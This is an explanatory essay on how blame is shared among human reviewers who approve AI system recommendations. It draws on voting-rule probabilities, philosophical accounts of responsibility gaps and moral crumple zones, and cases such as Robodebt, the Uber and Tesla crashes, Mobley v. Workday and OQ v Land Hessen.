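# Allocating blame among human reviewers who approve AI-driven decisions

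## What it means to approve an AI system's decision

Many organisations, including benefit offices, hospitals, banks and recruiters, have an AI system recommend a decision and a person approve it before it takes effect. The reviewer is the person who must approve or refuse the recommendation, and an approval is the recorded act that lets it take effect. When an approved decision turns out to be wrong, the organisation has to decide who is responsible, and that cannot be the software. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) take the standard view that AI systems are neither legal persons nor moral agents. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that build and test software, current governance rules assign responsibility for an AI system's risks to a named person or company.

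The law is one reason AI decisions have human reviewers. The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk, and its Article 14 calls for effective human oversight of them. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on software that ranks households for humanitarian aid, cites both provisions and adds its own rule that the software may queue a case for human review but may never reject anyone by itself. People who would not think of themselves as reviewers now approve AI decisions too. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, stop to ask that user for permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that this blurs the line between user and overseer.

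### Gates and switches

Not everyone who oversees an AI system approves its decisions. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts the possible roles by what would happen if the person did nothing. At a "gate", the process cannot produce an effective decision without the person's contribution, as when a benefit stops only once a caseworker clicks "approve". At a "switch", the decision goes ahead by default and the person can only interrupt or change it, as when a benefit stops on Friday unless somebody objects. Baum and Laux hold that these roles differ in kind, whereas an older scale of automation places them on neighbouring steps, as if a switch merely gave the machine slightly more authority.

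For blame, it matters whether a decision needs a person's approval or takes effect unless a person steps in. Approving a decision is an act, and the log normally records who did it and when. If a person doesn't step in, the decision looks the same whether they watched carefully and saw no reason to intervene or weren't paying attention.

For Baum and Laux, a required sign-off remains a gate "however routine" it becomes, but it is not necessarily oversight. In their view, overseeing a system requires being prepared and positioned to monitor it and to intervene in ways that substantially reduce its risks. A reviewer who approves every file without using judgement (rubber-stamping) therefore doesn't oversee any of the decisions, even though each one requires their approval.

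What the reviewer sees first also matters. Usually the AI system gives advice and the person then makes the final decision, so the person has to tell good advice from bad. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares this with an arrangement in which the person and the system judge the case independently before a person approves the final choice. In a comparison that drew on more than 50,000 human choices, the independent arrangement did better, even when people in the usual one had explanations of the AI system's advice. It did not do better where people were no more accurate than a coin flip.

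### One reviewer or several

In the simplest arrangement, there is one reviewer, whose refusal is final. Decisions with serious effects often have more than one. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a "four eyes" principle, under which more than one person should independently oversee a decision with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights, such as a withdrawal of funds. It also provides for a tie-breaker when they disagree and, if necessary, escalation to senior management.

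Several reviewers can work in sequence, each passing the file to the next, or in parallel. Either way, the organisation needs a rule for combining their answers. Under the strictest rule, any refusal blocks the AI system's decision. Under a looser one, the majority decides, and under the loosest, a single approval is enough.

*Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) considers a committee of n members that accepts a proposal when at least k of them approve it. Suppose each member approves a bad proposal with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that the committee accepts a bad proposal is then the sum, for every j from k to n, of C(n, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n. Raising k lowers that chance but raises the chance of rejecting a good proposal.

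To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose each reviewer approves 20% of wrong recommendations and refuses 10% of correct ones.

| Rule | Wrong recommendations that take effect | Right recommendations that the reviewers block |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10% |
| Three reviewers, any refusal stops it | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Three reviewers, one approval suffices | 48.8% | 0.1% |

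Adding reviewers is a safeguard only under some approval rules. Under the loosest rule, three reviewers let through more than twice as many errors as one reviewer would.

The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Sah recommends requiring the smallest number of approvals at which acting on the recommendation can be expected to do more good than harm. If nine in ten recommendations are right, two approvals and one refusal put the odds that a recommendation is right at about 23 to 1, which is the starting odds of 9 multiplied by (0.9² × 0.1) / (0.2² × 0.8). A majority is therefore enough unless a wrong decision does more than 23 times as much harm as a right one does good. A ratio that high is plausible for a decision to cut off someone's income, and an agency that accepts it should let any refusal stop the decision.

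All of this assumes that the reviewers err independently. If they do, a chain in which each person can refuse gives the same results as a parallel panel in which one refusal blocks the decision. In practice, the two differ in what each reviewer knows. Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared a "hierarchy", where a proposal must pass one manager after another, with a "polyarchy", where any manager can accept it alone. Sah reports that a manager in a polyarchy should typically set a stricter threshold, because nobody will check the proposal afterwards. Conversely, reviewers in a chain have a reason to be more lenient than they would be alone, even if none of them is lazy.

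Sah and Stiglitz found the conditions that favour polyarchies more plausible, but they were considering firms' investments, where a missed opportunity can be the more expensive mistake. In a polyarchy, one official out of three could stop a benefit, which few people would want. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) also weigh the gains from more extensive evaluation against its cost, much of which, for an agency, is staff time.

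The voting rule also determines how much power each reviewer has. A reviewer is pivotal if that person's refusal alone would have changed the outcome. When any refusal stops the decision and all three reviewers approve, each of them is pivotal. When a majority decides and all three approve, none of them is pivotal, because the other two approvals would have been enough. By Baum and Laux's definition, the majority panel as a whole is a gate, but no single member is.

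Some organisations give their reviewers different jobs. In an example from *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), one person might monitor a medical AI system's technical functions in aggregate while doctors evaluate individual outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers of oversight for a tool that assesses applicants. Staff in the real-time layer can ignore the tool's evaluation and judge the applicant themselves. Staff in the systemic layer can warn the others and switch the evaluation off. Compliance staff can do both and also propose fixes for unfairness. Only the real-time layer deals with individual applicants, so asking reviewers why they let a particular applicant through makes sense there but much less sense in the other two layers.

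### Five meanings of "responsible"

After a bad decision people ask who was responsible, and they may mean any of five things.

People who call a reviewer responsible for an AI system's decision may mean that approving such decisions was part of the reviewer's job. The reviewer has this responsibility before anything goes wrong. Porter and colleagues, who adapt a scheme by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, call it role-responsibility. They add that a task should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties.

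Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. A person can be accountable without being blamed if they give a full explanation that satisfies everyone.

A person is blameworthy, meaning that they deserve blame, if they acted wrongly and had enough control and knowledge to have acted otherwise. Porter and colleagues set similar conditions. The person must have been a cause of the outcome, been able in practice to choose differently, been in a position to foresee the consequences, and fallen short of a duty or a standard of care. Confusingly, they call this "moral accountability". The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises, also includes being accountable under moral responsibility. It is useful to separate accountability from blameworthiness, since an organisation may reasonably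 demand an explanation from someone who turns out to have done nothing wrong.

Liability is a legal duty to pay or to bear a penalty, and someone can be liable without being blameworthy. The standard case is vicarious liability, where the law makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong. The employer need not have helped cause the harm, according to *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI systems.

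An employee is open to discipline if a contract or staff rules allow the employer to warn, demote or dismiss them. Neither Porter and colleagues nor the Edinburgh Declaration lists this as a separate sense, though it is the one an employee is likely to feel first.

In this invented example, the five fall on different parties. A hospital buys an AI system that recommends drug doses. An engineer at the supplier knows that the latest update sometimes reads pounds as kilograms, but ships it anyway to meet a deadline. That night, a junior pharmacist is approving doses. One patient weighs 90 pounds, but her screen shows 90 kilograms. She has no other record to check this against, and she approves an overdose. The engineer is blameworthy. His employer is liable to the patient. The patient could also sue the engineer, but a company is usually the better target. The hospital's chief pharmacist, who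 was at home, is accountable because the hospital's board will want an explanation from her. The duty manager had left her shift an hour early. Staying would not have changed the dose, but she broke a staff rule and the hospital can discipline her for it.

In real cases, one person often fits several of the descriptions at once. The mistake is to infer one from another, moving from "it was her job to check" to "it was her fault" and then to "she has to go". Porter and colleagues resist the first inference. Having had a duty, or having been a cause, is at most a necessary condition for deserving blame, and the other conditions still need checking.

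### The benefit case

A benefits agency uses an AI system to recommend whether claimants should keep their payments. Because the system has merged two claimants' records, it recommends stopping a disabled person's benefit. A caseworker, a team leader and a quality officer must all approve the recommendation before it takes effect, so any one of them can block it by refusing. All three approve, and the claimant loses the benefit.

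The three reviewers approved the decision in different ways. The agency required the caseworker to clear 180 files in six hours, which comes to two minutes a file with no breaks. The caseworker spent the allotted two minutes on this one and missed the error. The team leader approved without opening the file. The quality officer opened it, noticed that the birth dates did not match, and approved anyway.

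The agency dismisses the caseworker. It dismisses nobody else.

The agency also has some evidence of how well the three reviewers normally work. In earlier tests, it planted errors in files, and each reviewer, working alone, caught 70% of them. The EDPS's checklist recommends such tests, along with recording how accurately and quickly people respond. It also recommends a maximum workload for each shift, whereas the caseworker effectively had a minimum.

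Real benefit and employment offices have worked under similar conditions. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes the Polish employment service, which from 2014 to 2019 used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to override the algorithm, but they had too many cases and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and generated debt notices from the discrepancies. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without a proper review, under targets that prioritized volume over accuracy.

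The benefit case raises three questions. The first is who is blameworthy, which may include whoever set the target of 180 files. The second is how much blame each person deserves, which is hard to settle when several people contributed to one outcome (philosophers call this the problem of many hands). The third is whether the agency can justify dismissing the caseworker while the team leader and the quality officer keep their jobs. Answering the first question does not settle the third. All three reviewers could be blameworthy and the agency could still have a sound reason to treat them differently, or the caseworker could deserve some blame and dismissal could still be far too harsh.

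## When the reviewer is to blame and when the organisation is

The dismissed caseworker, like many other reviewers, could argue that blame requires control and knowledge. Many reviewers lack the time, information or authority to refuse a bad recommendation, so they don't deserve blame for approving it.

The conclusion follows if both claims are true. Both are close to the truth, but they have exceptions that matter in real cases.

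### What control and knowledge require

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that a person must meet to oversee an AI system effectively:

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the risks are and which action would reduce them.
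- Self-control: the person can choose any of the available actions and carry it out, which includes being able to keep paying attention.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests their due.

According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk, whatever their intentions. Responsibility alone does not imply blame, since a reviewer who also has the right intentions and stops a bad decision is responsible for stopping it and deserves credit.

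This helps to sort failures of oversight. A reviewer has an excuse if refusing would have changed nothing, if the error was impossible to see, or if nobody could have stayed alert for that long. A reviewer who could have stopped the error and didn't care to has no excuse. The quality officer in the benefit case noticed the mismatched birth dates and approved anyway. Unless the officer has an explanation nobody has heard yet, that approval is the easiest of the three to blame on the reviewer.

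Most cases are less clear, because a reviewer can partly meet the conditions for blame. A reviewer who knows a little, or is half alert, deserves some blame, but less than a rested and well-informed colleague would.

People who oversee AI systems seem to judge themselves in a similar way. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. These results concern how responsible people feel, and a reviewer who feels like a bystander may still have had the power to refuse.

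Ignorance excuses reviewers only if they couldn't reasonably have found out, and some people prefer not to know. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI system's predictions. When explanations revealed that the system penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants became more likely to override it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided them less when the explanations looked purely financial, which suggests they didn't want to see the discrimination. A loan officer who turns someone down after choosing not to read the explanation can't plead ignorance, and whoever designed the bonus bears some of the blame too.

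The team leader in the benefit case didn't know about the error either, but only because they never opened the file. If they had time to open it, not knowing doesn't excuse them.

### Whether the reviewer could refuse

Reviewers who say they couldn't refuse may mean different things. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", where a person only seems able to influence the system, as with a stop button that doesn't work. They distinguish these from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting an entire production line for no reason. If the agency's software put every refused file back in the queue until somebody approved it, refusal would be a pseudo-option. It would be a real but unattractive option if the caseworker merely had to write a report after each refusal.

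The extra work or punishment a reviewer would face for rejecting a decision can reduce their blame for approving it without removing it. Half an hour of paperwork is a poor excuse for letting a disabled person lose their income, but a credible threat of dismissal is a much better one.

Some employees cannot override the AI at all. In *‘Let Me Explain’*, Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025) studied a large German bank whose management handed its loan decisions to an AI tool in 2017. Loan consultants entered the customer's data, clicked "make a decision" and had to explain the result to the customer, though they could not change it. When the tool rejected an application, it produced a page of reasons that often baffled them. One consultant wondered how someone with an above-average income and no debts could be in an "unstable financial situation".

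The consultants didn't approve anything, so they weren't reviewers and don't deserve blame for the rejections. But they may deserve blame for what they told customers. Mayer and colleagues, who spoke to 55 consultants and observed the bank for about 31 days, found that consultants hid the tool's reasons and made up their own, such as a new income threshold or a bad credit history. When one customer objected that he had no outstanding debts, the consultant kept insisting that his credit history must contain a negative entry.

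Nobody forced the consultants to invent reasons, so they are at least partly to blame for misleading people. But they were afraid of becoming redundant, and the bank had told them to justify decisions it hadn't equipped them to understand. A field study of one bank can't show how common this is. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026), which presents the same research to managers, adds that some customers left for a competitor.

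The study also covers recruiters at a consumer goods company. They rejected candidates who fell below a set threshold by clicking a button marked "filter out". They no longer had access to résumés or motivation letters, and many of them couldn't tell how the personality scores on their screens related to the tool's choices. Each click would look like a human decision in a log, but even a recruiter with full authority to disagree with the tool would have had little basis for doing so.

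### The caseworker's two minutes

The caseworker had causal power, because her refusal would have stopped the decision. Nothing suggests she had bad intentions. It is doubtful whether she had enough knowledge and self-control.

The evidence of the error was in the file, since the quality officer found it. If the two birth dates were side by side on the first screen, two minutes was plenty and the caseworker was careless. If she had to compare a form with a scanned letter forty pages later, few people would have noticed the error in two minutes. The agency could test whether other caseworkers catch such errors by giving them similar files and the same time limit.

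Her self-control depends partly on when she reached the file. Sterz and colleagues count exhaustion among the things that undermine it, along with work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. The hundred and seventieth file of the day is harder to review attentively than the twelfth, particularly without a break.

With a fixed target, the reviewer could have spent longer on this file only by taking time from other claimants' files. That weakens the reply the agency may make, that she should have taken longer when someone's income was at stake. If the agency counted refusals towards the target, she could also have refused to approve any decision she couldn't check properly, and claimants would have kept their money. But a reviewer who spends two minutes on a file and finds nothing wrong usually doesn't know that she has missed something. Unless the error was obvious, she deserves little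 or perhaps no blame for missing it.

### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

A drunk driver may have almost no control over the car by the time it crashes, but we still blame them because they chose to drink and then to drive. Philosophers call this tracing. A person who lacks control or knowledge now may be to blame because of something they did earlier.

Blame can be traced to an earlier choice only if that choice itself meets the conditions for blame. The person must have been free to choose differently and able to foresee roughly what could happen. Suppose an applicant for a caseworker's job can't interpret medical evidence but claims at the interview that she can. A year later she misreads a doctor's letter and approves a wrong decision. She is to blame for taking on a role she knew she couldn't perform, even if she did her best with the letter.

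Suppose the caseworker in the benefit case took the job when the target was 60 files a day, and stayed when it rose to 180. Staying wasn't obviously wrong, since leaving would have cost her a salary and her replacement would have faced the same target. But the agency could fairly expect her to warn a manager that she couldn't check files properly at that speed. If she did and the manager ignored the warning, the blame traces back to the manager.

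Tracing gets weaker the further the earlier choice is from the harm. A reviewer who skips a training day in March can't know which claimant will suffer for it in November, or whether any will. It is probably enough that she could foresee that sort of harm. It is harder to say whether she then deserves blame for the claimant's loss or only for skipping the training. If another reviewer skipped the same day and no claimant suffered for it, the two behaved equally badly.

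### The responsibility gap

If everyone involved in a decision has a good excuse, there may be nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias described this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We hold the makers and operators of an ordinary machine responsible for what it does because they can predict and control it. Matthias argued that when a machine goes on learning in use, neither its maker nor its operator can predict its behaviour, so nobody has enough control to be responsible for it.

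Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that if such a weapon committed a war crime, it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commanding officer and pointless to blame the weapon. Because he thinks a just war requires someone to answer for the deaths, he concluded that using these weapons would be wrong.

Requiring human approval closes the responsibility gap only if the reviewer has enough control and knowledge to deserve blame for the decision. Otherwise, the organisation can identify who approved the decision but still has no one who deserves the blame.

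In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that there are at least four responsibility gaps, with organisational and legal causes as well as technical ones. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame for the harm, which is the case that worried Matthias. In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain to those affected what they did and why, as with the consultants at the German bank. In a public accountability gap, citizens can't get an adequate explanation from an official body, as when a benefits agency can only tell a claimant that the system recommended the decision. An active responsibility gap opens before anything goes wrong, when the people who build and use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm or can't fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that systems that don't learn can also cause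 gaps. Robodebt fits this description, because comparing reported income with tax data requires no machine learning.

Other philosophers think the worry is exaggerated. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, because he sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machine. Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), asks his opponents to say more precisely when a gap occurs and why it would matter.

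Tracing also makes the culpability gap smaller. An official may be unable to predict a particular error but still know that the system makes errors. The official has full control over the decision to use it on people who depend on their payments. In the benefit case, somebody let the system merge records and somebody set the target, so a true culpability gap is unlikely. One could still occur if the agency had tested the system thoroughly and given its reviewers plenty of time, but a freak error had got through.

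Königs's question about why we should mind is a good one in that situation. The agency could restore the benefit, pay compensation and apologise without finding anyone to blame. An active responsibility gap is more worrying, because another error will probably happen if nobody considers it their job to prevent it.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also go to the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studied accidents in aviation and nuclear power, uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system over which they had little control. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the system, and the organisation behind it, from criticism. In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), Ben Wagner describes a similar pattern in self-driving cars, police checks on air passengers and content moderation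 at Facebook. He argues that a person in the loop may do little more than carry the liability for a process that is effectively automatic.

Someone in a moral crumple zone may still be partly to blame. In March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the test driver, whose job was to monitor the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at a phone. It also criticised Uber for inadequate safety procedures, weak supervision of its test drivers and a failure to deal with the complacency that automation encourages. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

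The test driver was what Baum and Laux call a switch, because the car drove on unless the driver stepped in. Both Uber and the driver contributed to the death. Long stretches of uneventful monitoring wear down anyone's attention, and Uber could have planned for that. But looking at a phone is a choice, and the driver knew what the job was. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. They charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation.

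In a civil case over a Tesla crash, jurors found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The driver was using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance feature, in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 when he dropped his phone and looked for it. His car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing a young woman and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver wasn't a defendant because he had already settled.

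The victims' lawyers blamed Tesla's design and the name "Autopilot". According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), they pointed in particular to three missing features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The Chamber and other business groups, who support Tesla, reply that these features weren't standard in 2019 and that no car of that year could have prevented the crash. They also point out that the driver was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features.

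*Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) describes an appeal filing in which the dead woman's estate and her boyfriend argue that the driver had been misled about Autopilot's safety. If he was, he is less to blame for trusting the car, but he still bears some blame because he knew that he wasn't looking at the road. The business groups have a point that it is unfair to judge a 2019 design by later standards, but what other carmakers did in 2019 can't settle whether Tesla misled its customers.

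Tesla bore a third of the blame but most of the damages. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* puts the compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's third is $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. But Marquette University Law School notes that if an injured driver had sued Tesla and a jury had found the same percentages, the driver would have received nothing in most states.

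The verdict isn't final. The trial judge refused to overturn it in February 2026 (*Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, Insurance Journal, 2026). In November, Tesla was still asking the federal appeals court to throw it out, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

### Companies that point to the human

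In *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, Montgomery (2026) argues that an organisation can shift blame to the software or to a person. Air Canada blamed the software in 2024, when it told a tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected this. If an organisation instead claims that a person made the decision, the record will support the claim, because it contains the person's approval and doesn't show whether refusing was practical.

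In *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiffs allege that the screening tools in Workday's recruitment software discriminate by race, age and disability. The lead plaintiff applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform without success. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m., which suggests that no recruiter read the application. Workday denies the claims, and told HR Dive that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes".

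In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated part of its hiring to the vendor's tools, even when the employer formally decides. She imagined a vendor deliberately selling employers a tool that, without their knowledge, screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would lack the knowledge that intentional discrimination requires, so if the vendor weren't liable as an agent, it seemed to her that nobody would be. She read the statutes in a way that closes this legal responsibility gap.

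On June 22, 2026, Lin let claims under California's anti-discrimination law go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she rejected Workday's argument that its liability depends on its customers' liability. Under that law, an agent is directly liable for its own part in discrimination. She dismissed one plaintiff's new race claim and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for its own hiring. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, or whether recruiters really control the outcome.

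UnitedHealth Group, an American health insurer, also points to human reviewers. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit, still open, by the families of patients who died. The families allege that the company used an algorithm to deny care that physicians had approved, although it knew that 90% of the denials were wrong. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. If so, the next step is to establish how much time, information and freedom those reviewers had.

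In the 2024 Workday order, Lin also cited an earlier appeals court decision that is some comfort to individual reviewers. It held that supervisors aren't personally liable under the federal laws against race and age discrimination at work. The appeals court reasoned partly that an employer who has to pay damages will soon correct the employee. A recruiter who approves a discriminatory rejection may well be to blame, but under those laws the victim has to sue a company.

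### What the organisation answers for

An organisation that requires human approval also decides how much control and knowledge its reviewers have. Each of the four conditions for effective oversight depends partly on management.

| Condition | What the organisation decides | In the benefit case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Whether a refusal takes effect, and what it costs the reviewer | Any refusal stops the decision |
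| Epistemic access | The tool, what the reviewer sees, training, time per file | Merged records, two minutes a file |
| Self-control | Length of shifts, breaks, variety of work | Six hours with no break |
| Fitting intentions | Targets, bonuses, conflicting duties | A target that counts files cleared |

Employers influence reviewers' intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who must both prevent unfairness in hiring and invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfair result is to interview people who look weaker on paper. Making reviewers more accountable may make them more careful, but if they have to file a report each time they override the system, some will leave its errors uncorrected. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may not be able to stop a person with bad intentions, but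 suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

The employer is also responsible for training reviewers. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people get better at spotting a system's errors if they see some during training. An agency that shows new reviewers only correct recommendations teaches them to approve by default. Even good training won't help reviewers whose targets leave them no time to use it.

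An organisation is responsible for its choice of tool even if another company built the tool. Lin stated explicitly in the 2024 order that employers can't escape liability for discrimination by delegating hiring to a third party. Moral blame depends partly on what the buyer could have found out. A benefits agency that never asked how its system matches records is in much the same position as the team leader who didn't open the file.

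None of this automatically clears the reviewers. Sterz and colleagues allow for the reviewer and the organisation using the system to share responsibility when each had the power, knowledge and self-control to prevent the harm. The quality officer's approval and the agency's failings, including the target, don't excuse each other.

Philosophers disagree about whether an organisation can itself deserve blame or whether only the people in it can. The agency can owe an explanation and compensation either way. If only people can deserve blame, the obvious candidate is the manager who set the target of 180 files. The manager could have set a lower target, could work out that this one allowed two minutes a file, and presumably had more than two minutes to decide on it. The agency's own tests had shown that each reviewer working alone missed 30% of planted errors. The manager might answer that three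 reviewers would catch what one missed. That would be reasonable if all three were checking the files, and the manager should have made sure that they were.

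## What makes an approval a rubber stamp

The team leader in the benefit case approved a decision without opening the file, which most people would call a rubber stamp. Rubber-stamping means approving without exercising the judgement that the approval is supposed to certify. Whether an approval is a rubber stamp therefore depends on what the reviewer did before clicking. A log may record little more than the click, so four other kinds of approval can leave the same entry.

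| Kind of approval | What the reviewer did | In the benefit case |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber stamp | Could have judged the case but didn't | Team leader |
| Honest miss | Judged the case properly and overlooked the error | Possibly the caseworker |
| Justified reliance | Trusted a tool known to be accurate, as the organisation's rules allowed | Nobody |
| Approval under an impossible quota | Had no time to judge the case | Probably the caseworker |
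| Approval despite a noticed fault | Judged the case, found a fault and approved anyway | Quality officer |

The quality officer noticed a fault and approved the decision anyway, so the approval wasn't a rubber stamp. This is usually worse than rubber-stamping a decision, as the team leader did, without knowing that anything was wrong. It would be less bad if the officer had taken the mismatched birth dates for a typing error, because the officer would then have exercised judgement, though poorly.

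How to classify the caseworker's approval depends on whether two minutes was enough time to find the error. If it was, she may have made an honest miss, perhaps because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. If it wasn't, her approval protected the claimant no better than the team leader's did, but the agency was responsible because it gave her too little time. The team leader had enough time and was solely responsible for giving a worthless approval.

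The team leader might claim to have relied on the system because it is usually right. Whether that is a good defence depends on what an approval means. Suppose the agency had found that the system's error rate was tiny and told team leaders to open one file in ten. A team leader who approved the other nine unopened would be following the agency's policy, though the policy might be a bad one. But if an approval means "I have checked this file", the team leader certified something false, however accurate the system is. The system's accuracy also doesn't justify skipping a check that is meant to catch its rare errors.

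### Human involvement under European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing". The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a loan. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice read this as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where the person explicitly consents, or where a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards.

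*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2018. Under the guidelines, a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies the system's output without any actual influence on the result, so an organisation can't avoid the prohibition just by having someone click to approve. Oversight has to be more than a "token gesture". It must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

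The AEPD turns this into questions about the reviewer's powers, training, independence and means. A prison officer who carries out a judge's parole decision isn't a reviewer of the risk score behind it, because the officer can't change the decision or the score. Someone who can change the decision may still lack independence, for example if the organisation limits how many decisions a person may dispute. They may also lack time. The AEPD gives the example of someone who must oversee decisions on 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long, which means reading 21 pages a minute. The caseworker would have to read that fast if her files averaged 42 pages.

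Reviewers also need to be able to add something to the algorithm's assessment. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if the people assessing it have no room to consider factors that the algorithm ignores. It gives the examples of a misplaced comma that makes an amount look fraudulent, which a person would quickly recognise as a typo, and an address field that is empty because the address is protected. The draft suggests asking whether assessors have more information than the algorithm and whether they can correct its data. In the benefit case, a reviewer who saw only the merged record would be checking the system's conclusion against data the system had wrongly merged.

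The legal test applies to the decision, so its result can differ greatly from a judgement about any one reviewer. The quality officer had the power to refuse, looked at the file and noticed the problem. That was arguably the only meaningful human involvement in the case, so the agency might pass the test because of the reviewer who behaved worst. If the caseworker had been the only reviewer, the agency might well have failed the test because of her two-minute review, and that would be a reason to blame the agency rather than her.

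### SCHUFA, Uber and Ola

*OQ v Land Hessen* concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its method. It withheld the details as trade secrets and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

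The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was too low. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the score plays such a "determining role". Otherwise, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score because it didn't decide on the loan, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

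This is the closest the Court has come to treating a low refusal rate as proof of automation. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) observes that the ruling rests on a factual finding about how banks used the scores. But the finding concerned how often banks followed a score, and a loan officer might follow one after reading the whole application and agreeing with the score. The Court needed to know what determined the outcome, but an employer who wants to accuse that loan officer of rubber-stamping needs to know what the officer did.

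The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at reviewers in April 2023, in a case brought by four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently closed for alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that software flagged the drivers and two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision. Internal rules required the team to consider other facts as well as the software's information. Both members had to agree, so either could have kept a driver's account open by refusing. According to the law firm De Clercq, a lower court had accepted this as meaningful human involvement in 2021.

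The appeal court did not accept that there had been real human intervention for three of the drivers. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court held that Uber had not shown that the team's checks were much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber gave no examples or numbers of drivers whose cases the team had decided on the basis of a conversation with them. The fourth driver had been interviewed before losing their account, and BDK Advokati reports that the court found real human intervention plausible in that case.

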